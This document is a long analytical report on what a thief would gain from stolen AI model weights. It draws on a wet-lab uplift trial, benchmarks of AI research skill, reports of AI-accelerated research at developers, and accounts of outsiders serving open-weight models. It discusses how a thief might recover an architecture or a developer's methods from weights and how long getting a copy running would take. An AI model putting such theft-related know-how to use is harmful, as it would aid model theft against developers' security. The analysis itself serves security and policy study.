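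People who forecast the result beforehand were also too optimistic. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked virologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records to predict the result. Hong and colleagues report their predictions as 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models. Both predictions were too high, and the benefit they expected from the models did not appear in the main outcome.

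The models in the trial dated from August 2025 or earlier, and today's are much stronger. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, has therefore proposed running such trials about every six months. It also points out that a trial measures the model and its user together. Two-fifths of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work, though pictures might have helped the models diagnose faults. But more practice with the models might not have helped, since the participants who used them most were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

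### How both results can be true

Somatic knowledge, the kind held in the body, partly explains the difference between the written tests and work at the lab bench. The writer of a troubleshooting question has already noticed that something is wrong, described it in the right terms and narrowed the causes to a short list. A beginner with a dish of cells has to notice that they look unhealthy, work out what to ask, and then follow the advice without contaminating anything. Even if the model's answer is correct, the beginner still has to do all the looking and handling, with no experience of either.

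An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose that a participant succeeds only if they have both the right instructions and hands practised enough to follow them, and that the two are independent:

share who succeed = share with the right instructions × share with the hands

If the internet gives 60% of beginners the right instructions and a model gives them to 90%, a written test will show a gain of 30 percentage points. But if only a tenth of beginners become skilful enough with their hands in eight weeks, success at the bench will rise from 6% to 9%. In groups the size of those in the trial, that is about five people against seven, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model has still raised the chance of success by a ratio of 1.5, close to the 1.42 in the pooled estimate.

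But the trial also contains evidence that participants struggled with more than manual skill. The researchers expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the task on which models helped most clearly. Far fewer people finished assembling the DNA, which depends on choosing the right fragments and materials before starting the physical work. Models often gave participants the wrong sequences and reagents for this task, and beginners had no way to notice.

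Stronger models still have trouble with this kind of planning. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of designing such work on a computer, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that called for a full protocol. It failed all ten attempts at 14 of those 50 tasks. The models could do many of the individual operations but often failed to combine them into a plan that someone could carry out. Some plans had no workable route from the materials supplied to the finished product.

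The gap between answering questions and doing the work also appears when no human hands are involved. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reviews a study in which language models designed, ran and analysed experiments with an atomic-force microscope, which feels out a surface with a very fine tip. Models that answered questions about the field well could not reliably operate the microscope. Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can notice and recover from its own errors, which a long procedure requires.

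A buyer or thief with trained staff would therefore get more from the same model than the trial's participants did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with even basic university training in biology may benefit more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Written instructions for the bomb likewise helped experienced readers most.

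### Video and robots

A video can show some bodily knowledge that text leaves out, such as the angle of the hand and the speed of the movement, which the person demonstrating might never think to mention. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This was their opinion, not a measured effect, and the benefit of having a model didn't vary with how much participants searched YouTube. Still, their answers suggest that files can convey more of a manual skill than the word "tacit" implies, provided the learner also has a bench to practise at.

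A recorded demonstration gives learners no feedback on their mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality, which lays instructions over what the wearer sees, might combine demonstration with advice. To do this well, a model would have to interpret the scene reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed counting the objects in an image and reasoning about physical space among the tasks that leading systems still had difficulty with.

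Robots could remove the need for a person to learn the skill. Laboratory robots have begun to do some manual work by calculation, like the bicycle-riding robot that Collins imagined. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes BioMARS, a system in which models write a protocol, translate it into instructions for a two-armed robot and check for mistakes as the robot works. BioMARS grew cells and moved them to fresh dishes about as well as people working by hand. A third to a half of the trial's participants failed to complete roughly the same task.

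Once a robot can do such a job, the manual skill is in software that a thief can copy along with everything else, but the thief also needs the robot. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of how AI might help scientists with physical work, describes robotic arms for tasks such as pipetting as still expensive and inflexible. They are mostly found in large industrial operations, and people in most university laboratories do this work by hand. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that a highly automated laboratory can still be limited to a narrow range of tasks. For now, robots can replace skilled people in only a few procedures, and suitable machines for those procedures are scarce.

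### Which of Collins's three kinds the models reached

Models have done best with relational knowledge, the kind that people could write down but haven't. Open-weight models now score more than twice as high as experts on the virology test, which covers this kind of knowledge almost exclusively. Anyone can download those models, so this know-how is already available to people who once would have had to ask a colleague. The support assistant also picked up relational knowledge, namely good agents' habits that no manual had recorded.

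The laboratory evidence on somatic knowledge is weak in both directions. The models of 2025 probably helped beginners a little, but beginners still had to train their own eyes and hands. This offers AI developers little reassurance about their own secrets, because very little AI research is manual.

The support study is the only one of these experiments that involves collective knowledge. Living language is one of Collins's examples of such knowledge. Before the assistant arrived, agents in the Philippines would wish American customers "a blessed day", which is correct English but not a common greeting in the United States. With the assistant, agents wrote more like native speakers of American English, and those in the Philippines improved most. Another language model scored the writing, after its scoring had been checked against human judgement. So a model can learn a community's unwritten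 conventions well enough to pass them on to outsiders.

However, those conventions were fairly stable, and so was the software the agents supported. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that where products change quickly, a model trained on old chats might spread outdated practice. They also found that the best agents followed more of the suggestions over time, even though this made their chats slightly worse. Later versions of the model could then have fewer new solutions to learn from. Collins's objection concerned this need for continual renewal, and a study of one company over a few months can't settle it. The virology test can't either, because it needs questions whose answers experts already agree on. In a new field, experts have not yet agreed, and much of a good researcher's skill is deciding which experiment to run next.

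## Tests of research skill in AI models

Research skill matters more than any other expertise in a stolen model, because a model that can do AI research can help the thief build its successor. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee imagines a developer whose unreleased model speeds up its research fivefold. A rival that stole the model could use it to speed up its own research.

In the formula for the lead, d + (k − 1) × T, this would lower k. Suppose the slow follower takes three times as long as the leader because the leader's model doubles its researchers' pace, and better chips and more experienced staff account for another factor of 1.5. If the copied model also doubles the pace of the follower's researchers, k falls from 3 to 1.5, and the lead at the next model falls from 13 months to 1 + (1.5 − 1) × 6 = 4 months.

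A research project involves choosing a question, predicting which idea will work, implementing it, debugging it and interpreting the results. Implementation is the most codified part, since papers, manuals and public code describe most of the techniques. Debugging takes more experience, because a faulty training run can finish without an error message. Interpretation also takes experience, for example to tell a real improvement from a lucky run. Researchers usually regard choosing questions and predicting outcomes as the most tacit skills. They call these skills "taste" or "intuition" and acquire them by watching many ideas succeed or fail.

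### Predicting which idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could predict research results. The model read descriptions of two ideas for reaching the same goal, such as two ways of handling long documents, and had to say which had worked better. The descriptions left out the results. Each pair came from a single conference paper that had compared the ideas on at least three benchmarks, and the idea that won on more of them counted as better. Students checked all 1,585 test pairs against the original papers.

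OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with a tool for searching earlier papers, got 51.9% of the pairs right. After further training on 6,000 older pairs, it got 77%. The test presented each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored about 25%, so the 51.9% score before further training may reflect some skill.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers who work on language models and related systems. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per answer. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the trained system. Counting only the best expert on each topic, picked after the scores were in, raised the experts' total to 27 (60%). With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. The comparison shows that experts found the task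 very hard, but it's weak evidence that the system beats the best of them.

A model could also score well by remembering published results. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues included in every test pair at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and limited the search tool to papers from before that date. They then tested the system on 33 ideas that had never appeared online. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one to find out whether it beat an existing method. The system correctly predicted 21 of the 33 outcomes (63.6%), which is encouraging but could be luck.

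The system could also have done well by using a shortcut, such as picking whichever idea looked newer, because new methods usually win in the papers that introduce them. But its accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas had little effect. Wen and colleagues then had a language model suggest other shortcuts and kept 289 for testing. On average, the system scored 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% on the others. It may therefore have relied a little on some of these shortcuts, but they cannot explain most of its success.

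The training data named the winners but didn't explain why they had won. When Wen and colleagues trained the model to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy was only about 48%, possibly because its reasoning was poor to begin with. The successful version learned from examples, the way a program learns to recognise chairs. They call it a black box, so it has acquired some research intuition that nobody has put into words.

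A follower would not have to steal this skill, since the training pairs came from public papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that cheaper models, trained for a similar task, did as well as leading models or better. A leading developer could also train on its own failed experiments, which papers mostly leave out. Stealing the weights would then give a follower judgement it could not get from public sources.

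Anthropic has run a test closer to daily research, comparing a model's choice of next step in a research session with the human researcher's. According to gentic.news, Anthropic's best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is a change from level with the researchers to clearly ahead, at least on the sessions Anthropic chose and by Anthropic's standard of a better step.

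### Rebuilding published research

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets AI agents a task like the one that defeated laser-builders who had only written sources. An agent receives a machine-learning paper and has to reproduce the work from scratch by understanding the paper, writing the code and running the experiments. The test uses 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. The original researchers helped divide the work into 8,316 small requirements, so the marking reflects what they knew to be important.

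The best agent in 2025 used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and earned an average of 21%. On a subset of the papers, people with advanced training in machine learning did better. That model is long out of date, and scores on such tests can rise quickly. CORE-Bench is an easier test in which the agent receives the original code and data and has to rerun everything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates on CORE-Bench rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to about as high as the test can measure fifteen months later.

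The tests differ in how much tacit knowledge they require. In CORE-Bench, the original researchers have already turned their decisions into code, so the agent mainly has to get it running. In PaperBench, the agent has to supply whatever the paper leaves out. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades the code without running it, so a high score on that version does not show that the experiment works. High scores on the full test could also overstate the skill of newer models, because the papers have been public for over two years and those models may have trained on them or on later code that implements them.

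### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. Length here means the time that skilled people need, however long the model takes. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which has this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80% reliability only on tasks shorter than seven hours.

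*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest time horizon for public models on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers is 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

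The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tenfold increases in the horizon may also not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

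METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes a researcher valuable to a particular team. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Real work usually depends on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with existing code. The people timed for the human baseline were skilled but new to the projects, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner.

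To test judgement, METR had models design new evaluations of AI, a task close to choosing a research question. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, but it can take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. These results are the best evidence here that the most tacit part of research is still missing from the weights, although Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

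### What developers report about their own research

Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026). At OpenAI, agents in the research organisation were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday as of mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's figure measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they do.

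OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

The agents' performance was uneven in OpenAI's November figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. The Rundown AI notes that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. The success rates also leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. How tacit a skill is for people therefore does not reliably predict how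 hard it is for a model, since the agents do well at some of the monitoring that experienced engineers once did but struggle with some of the implementation, which is supposed to be the codified part.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. Naam extrapolates from benchmark results to estimate the length of task that agents can complete with 80% reliability. The estimated lengths are 33 times those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those from Google's. Part of the gap may arise because some internal tasks turn out to be impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

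The overall effect on research still appears to be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's view that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

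Staff give higher estimates of their own speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff of about a twelvefold speed-up. The two figures are compatible, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. But people judge their own speed poorly. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found the results to be weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

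### Weights, harness or compute

A thief who took only the weights would not get everything behind these results, because some of the performance came from the harness. Wen and colleagues' study allows a rough estimate of how much each contributed. On 600 of their test pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42% alone and 53% with a search tool that summarised whole papers. This tool is part of the harness, which therefore added 11 percentage points. Further training, which changes the weights, added another 25 points on the full test. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45% to 53.7%, so most of the gain depended on starting with a strong model. A follower could easily rebuild this harness because it used a commercial search service and public papers.

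METR's horizons also depend on the harness and the compute. Before a test, its staff use practice tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. Afterwards they check that the model had enough tokens. But METR's tasks don't require a developer's internal documents or experienced colleagues, so its results are a better guide than the developers' figures to what a well-equipped thief would get. The developers' figures describe models working with the staff and records of the company that built them.

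Some agents benefit more from extra compute than others. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* notes that two standard agents in the original PaperBench tests gained little from running for longer than an hour. More running time could not overcome the limitations of the model or its harness. Today's agents can use far more compute, and Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on them. A follower with the same weights but a small budget could get much less research out of them, even before paying for the experiments.

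### Could a thief ask the model for its developer's methods?

General research skill, such as knowing how to compare two training methods fairly, is useful in any laboratory. A developer also has private methods, such as a particular mix of training data or a trick that keeps large training runs stable. Anthropic evidently considers such information valuable, since it said it had cut "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" from METR's report.

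Stealing a model does not automatically reveal how its developer trained it. The text that the model learns to predict does not include the step size η in the training rule, the data mix, or the experiments that failed. A model can describe these reliably only if they appeared in its training material or someone supplies them while it runs.

Banerjee reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how to build the next one, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents or let its weights keep changing as it worked. In those cases, a thief could get the methods by asking the model. A reader replied that current models don't reveal the insights behind their training, and doubted that the training data contained those insights. The reader thought that even a copy taken before the later rounds of training might not reveal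 them, but that a thief might work out some of the training data from the weights, and that certain file formats would reveal more of the design. Neither had tested these claims, and Banerjee describes his post as hastily written.

A developer's own use of AI could make the exception more common. When agents write much of a company's research code and monitor its training runs, the records of that work are excellent training data for the next model, but they also contain the company's methods. This is the Codifier's Curse inside an AI laboratory, and it would apply even if the model could not state the methods on request. If the model had learned to write training code as its developer does, a thief could ask it for such code and read the methods there.

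A developer can avoid this by keeping internal documents out of the training data and in the harness, where the model can read them during a task. Stolen weights would then lack the methods in those documents, though a thief who also took the harness and its files would have them. To test whether a model trained on internal documents reveals their contents, a developer could plant an invented technique in a few of them and ask people who had never read the documents to try to get the model to describe it.

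## What outsiders get when they run published weights

A thief has to get a stolen model running before they can use any skill it contains. Companies that host open-weight models face much the same task. They start with an exact copy of a model that someone else trained, and have to make it work with their own chips, software and staff. If the copy does worse than the original, the shortfall is a rough measure of what the weights leave out. The time hosts need to get the model working helps estimate d, the delay in the formula for the lead.

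The main flaw in this comparison is that the developer wants the hosts to succeed. On 27 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how Moonshot and the chipmaker NVIDIA worked with the makers of SGLang, a free program for serving models to many users, so that it could run K3 that same day. Moonshot also wrote part of the support for K3 in vLLM, another free serving program, according to vLLM (2026). In *How to build a day zero API for Kimi K3*, the hosting company Baseten thanks Moonshot for early access to the weights. A thief would get none of this help and might not even get the documentation.

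In *Kimi K3 from day zero*, the host Umans reports serving K3 on release day with no briefing and only the public download from Moonshot. But it used SGLang and vLLM, so it still benefited indirectly from Moonshot's help.

### From a file to a working model

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model being available and being accessible, since people who can download a model may still lack the means to use it. Chips are the most obvious requirement. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips at one byte per weight, and eleven at two bytes. DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs eight of the larger H200 chips, which together cost about $256,000 in early 2025, not including servers.

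The number format determines how much memory the weights take up. K3 stores most of its weights in a format called MXFP4, which uses four bits per weight plus an eight-bit scale factor for each group of 32 weights:

bits per weight = 4 + 8/32 = 4.25

2.8 × 10¹² weights × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 1.49 × 10¹² bytes

Umans gives the actual size as about 1.56 terabytes. The difference probably comes from the parts of the model that Moonshot keeps at higher precision. Software that misreads the scale factors will produce nonsense, which is easy to notice. The damage is harder to notice when someone converts the weights to a coarser format to save money, because the model still writes fluently but makes more mistakes.

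The software also has to match the model's architecture. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with many parallel blocks, called experts, and it sends each token through only a few of them. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists details from Moonshot's published settings file, including 93 layers, 896 experts (16 of which process each token), and an unusual activation function (the formula the model applies to numbers between multiplications). A thief could work out the number of experts from the sizes of the arrays in the weight file, but not how many to use per token, or the activation function and its two constants.

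In a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant guessed that working these out could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the architecture contained. The same person recalled that getting Google's Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper and a faulty implementation to start from. The top of that range is hard to believe, because a thief can check each guess by measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text. This makes a missing constant quick to find, though it helps less with a kind of layer nobody outside the company has seen. Participants also thought that anyone able to steal the weights could probably steal some of the code, which would answer most of these questions.

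A model this large has to be split across many chips, which exchange results at every layer. If the split is bad, the model runs out of memory or the chips sit idle waiting for each other. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes running K3 with SGLang on two servers, where the weights filled about 103 of the 141 gigabytes of memory on each chip. The special version of vLLM for K3 failed on the same machines because of a memory bug. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficiency.

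### A copy that could not use its tools

The remaining pieces are small, but errors in them can do a lot of damage. A chat template turns a conversation into a single stretch of text in the format the model was trained on, with markers showing whose turn it is. A tool-call parser finds requests to use a tool in the model's output, so that the harness can act on them. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of what happened when both went wrong for Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model.

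The engineer ran Moonshot's test of about 4,000 requests. On Moonshot's own service, K2 made about 1,290 valid tool calls and no malformed ones. The same weights on vLLM made 218. There were three causes:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so K2 often carried on the conversation as plain text. As a security measure, vLLM discarded any setting that the template did not openly declare, and this marker depended on one of those.
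- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list. The template expected text, so it printed the list's programming code into the conversation.
- K2 sometimes labelled a call "search:2" where Moonshot's format required "functions.search:2". The parser then threw away the whole call.

After Moonshot corrected the template, K2 made 1,007 valid calls on vLLM, 78% as many as on Moonshot's service. It also made 318 invalid calls, often to tools that were not available in the current request. Moonshot's service uses a component called the Enforcer to stop the model from generating the names of unavailable tools, but vLLM had no equivalent.

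The engineer found the most damaging fault alone, by building the text by hand and seeing most of the failures disappear. Moonshot's staff explained that K2 produced the bad labels by imitating labels in old messages. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by renaming the old labels before the model sees them. This is relational tacit knowledge, the kind the laser-builders needed, because it is easy to write down once someone knows that outsiders lack it. A thief could not ask Moonshot's staff, but if the developer sold access to the same model, the thief could still notice the shortfall by sending both copies the same requests. If the model were unreleased, the thief could not make that comparison and might mistake a badly configured copy for a mediocre model.

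### How much hosts differ

Moonshot wrote its test because K2's performance varied between hosts and customers had no easy way to check it, according to its announcement, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). Others also found differences between hosts for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis obtained from different hosts on the AIME, a competition mathematics exam. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis's *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered 15 hosts with a broader set of tests and expressed each result as a percentage of the score from the company's own copy of the model.

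| Host | AIME, 15 August 2025 | AIME, 20 August 2025 | Percentage of reference score, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% | 78% |

Six hosts were at 93.3% from the start. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request got medium effort. Microsoft fixed this within days. The lowest score, 36.7%, came from CompactifAI, which serves heavily compressed versions of models, so its customers were not really using the same weights.

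The late-2026 column comes from a different test, so it can't show whether a particular host improved. But it shows that large gaps can exist more than a year after release, even at a company with Google's expertise. The median host, though, reached 98% of the reference, and 13 of the 15 reached at least 90%. The combination of hardware and software can also affect results. Durner found differences of 10 percentage points or more on some security tests between two set-ups running gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of the model.

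Some of these gaps come from hosts saving money rather than lacking know-how. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the worst hosts of GLM-5.2 scored half the reference or less on hard reasoning questions because they cut off the model's output before it had finished reasoning. A thief who wanted good answers could raise the output limit. The gap in tool calling looks more like a lack of know-how. Some gpt-oss hosts scored 22% on it, against 37% for the reference, because they handled the call format differently.

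The reference copies are evidence that a competent outsider with good instructions can get nearly all of a model's accuracy. Artificial Analysis runs each one on eight NVIDIA B200 chips, using the recommended settings from the developer and the serving program, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's own service scored only slightly higher than the reference copy, and most other hosts matched it.

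Moonshot has since put more effort into the instructions. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* argues that the knowledge to run open weights correctly must be open too. Moonshot found that differences between hosts were widespread and that many early complaints came from wrong settings for choosing the next token, so it released a wider set of checks with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. The checks take about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, and hosts can now run them on early copies of a model.

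### Rebuilding DeepSeek's serving system

A copied model can give perfect answers and still be far too expensive to use. DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models unusually efficiently, and LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how outsiders reproduced its method on 96 H100 chips in 12 servers.

The system uses separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer one token at a time depends more on memory, so doing both on the same chips slows both down. The system also spreads the model's experts over many chips, so each chip holds fewer weights and has room to work on more conversations at once. Because some experts are used much more than others, the software copies the most used ones, bringing the total from 256 to 288. It also splits each batch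 in half, so that chips can calculate with one half while they exchange data for the other.

The LMSYS system read prompts of about 4,000 tokens at 50,302 tokens per second per server, 20% below the 62,713 in DeepSeek's published measurements. In a simulation that spread work perfectly evenly across the model's experts, it reached 59,337. It wrote answers at 17,373 tokens per second per server, 6.6% below DeepSeek's 18,598, but the LMSYS figure is partly simulated. DeepSeek's system predicts more than one token at a time. LMSYS had not fully built this feature, so it imitated the workload and assumed that 70% of the extra predictions would be right. LMSYS used nine servers for this test and DeepSeek used sixteen, which probably put LMSYS at a disadvantage.

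The new system generated answers about five times as fast as an ordinary way of splitting the model over the same chips. An outsider without it would get the same answers but need roughly five times the hardware to produce them at the same rate, so a thief could run fewer copies on given hardware.

The work went quickly, but LMSYS had a lot of help. DeepSeek had published its measurements, its design for overlapping calculation and communication, and its software for moving data between experts, multiplying their weights and balancing their load. It released these in late February and early March 2025, and LMSYS published its results about nine weeks later, on 5 May. The LMSYS team thanked more than forty people by name, including engineers from NVIDIA and LinkedIn. Its system also had flaws, including a wait of two to five seconds before the first token of an answer.

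After that, the know-how was public and could be used for other models. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) applied the same method to Moonshot's K2 by 20 July, on 128 H200 chips. Someone who stole a model's weights today would start from these programs.

They would help less with an architecture that breaks their assumptions, as K3's did. Serving programs normally save their work on the beginning of a conversation so that they don't have to read it again at every turn. Most models keep a separate record for each token, so it is easy to return to an earlier point. Most of K3's layers instead keep a running summary that overwrites itself, and a program can only return to points where it has saved a snapshot. This is the part that Moonshot wrote for vLLM. On its own service, Moonshot charges $3.00 per million tokens of new input and $0.30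 for input it has saved, and finds saved input more than 90% of the time in coding work. At exactly 90%, the average price is

0.9 × $0.30 + 0.1 × $3.00 = $0.57

If prices roughly reflect costs, someone with K3's weights but without this software would pay about five times as much to process the input.

### One model in several harnesses

A copied model also needs a harness for long tasks, and a thief may not have the one its developer built. Moonshot tested K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code, and in other harnesses.

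| Test | Kimi Code | Another harness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (repairing software) | 67.5 | 67.3, with mini-SWE-agent |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 (varied programming) | 72.9 | 73.7, with Claude Code |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports the DeepSWE scores, and SemiAnalysis reports both scores for the other test. The scores differ by less than one point, and in one case a rival's harness did slightly better. Anyone can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, and its source code has leaked. If these results are typical, keeping a general programming harness secret gives a developer little protection.

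Running without tools lowers K3's scores much more, though outsiders can easily supply tools like search and Python. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools and 56.0 with them. On ZeroBench, which tests reasoning about images, its score rose from 23 to 41 when it could write and run Python programs.

A harness can also break a model by leaving something out. Moonshot trained K3 with all of its earlier reasoning available at every turn, and warns that the model's work may become "highly unstable" if the harness doesn't pass that reasoning back. Many harnesses could omit it, and someone who had only the weights would have to work out from K3's poor results that the reasoning was needed.

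These are also public benchmarks, where every harness can give the model everything it needs, so they can't measure what a model loses without a company's internal tools and records.

### Days, months or years?

A competent outsider with documentation and enough chips can get a copied model running in days if its architecture is familiar. Finding the faults that lower its accuracy without obvious signs may take weeks, and longer if nobody checks. In the DeepSeek case, a large group of specialists using the developer's own libraries took about two months to serve the model as cheaply as the developer does.

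Nobody has published a test in which outsiders had to run a model with a new architecture and no instructions, as a thief might. Several months seems a reasonable guess for how long a well-staffed team would need, or less if the code came with the weights. It could take much longer if the model depends on private software or special chips, since code is largely useless without the libraries it calls, as Solaiman and colleagues point out.

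Taking a few months to get a copy running adds relatively little to a slow follower's lag. In the invented example at the start, the slow follower took one month and was thirteen months behind at the next model. If it took three months, it would be fifteen months behind, still mostly because of its slower development. An inefficient serving system can slow that development further, though, by using up chips that its researchers need.

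AI coding agents probably shorten the delay, because much of the work is writing and tuning kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on particular chips. Moonshot reports that an early version of K3 did most of its team's kernel optimisation late in K3's development. In a separate test, K3 and other models each had up to 24 hours to speed up four kernel tasks, two of which came from K3's unusual design. K3 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A follower could give this work to any strong open-weight model before the stolen one was running.

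Agents are less dependable at making all the parts work together. In figures OpenAI released in November, its agents failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks involving inference. Agents are likely to do best when they can compare their outputs with correct ones. A follower can buy correct outputs if the model is on public sale, but not if the developer has never released it.

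## Field evidence on knowledge that stays inside an organisation

A thief who gets a copied model running correctly may still get less out of it than its developer does. A common reply to the theft argument is that a model performs well at the company that built it partly because people and systems there supply knowledge that the weights lack. For example, a colleague might tell the model which of two similar datasets is the corrected one, or a project file might record why an odd-looking setting must not change. If this knowledge accounts for much of a model's performance, AI should help less with work that depends on unwritten knowledge, and the same model should perform worse outside the company.

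### Developers who knew their code

METR ran the best-known relevant field trial, though it did not study theft. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who help maintain open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

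Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on that job. Developers with permission could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They worked on 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, and recorded their time, including any changes that reviewers asked for. Because the list came before the random draw, AI could not look good merely by producing more code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. The measure was

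S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

After adjusting for the predicted difficulty of each task, Becker and colleagues estimated that developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

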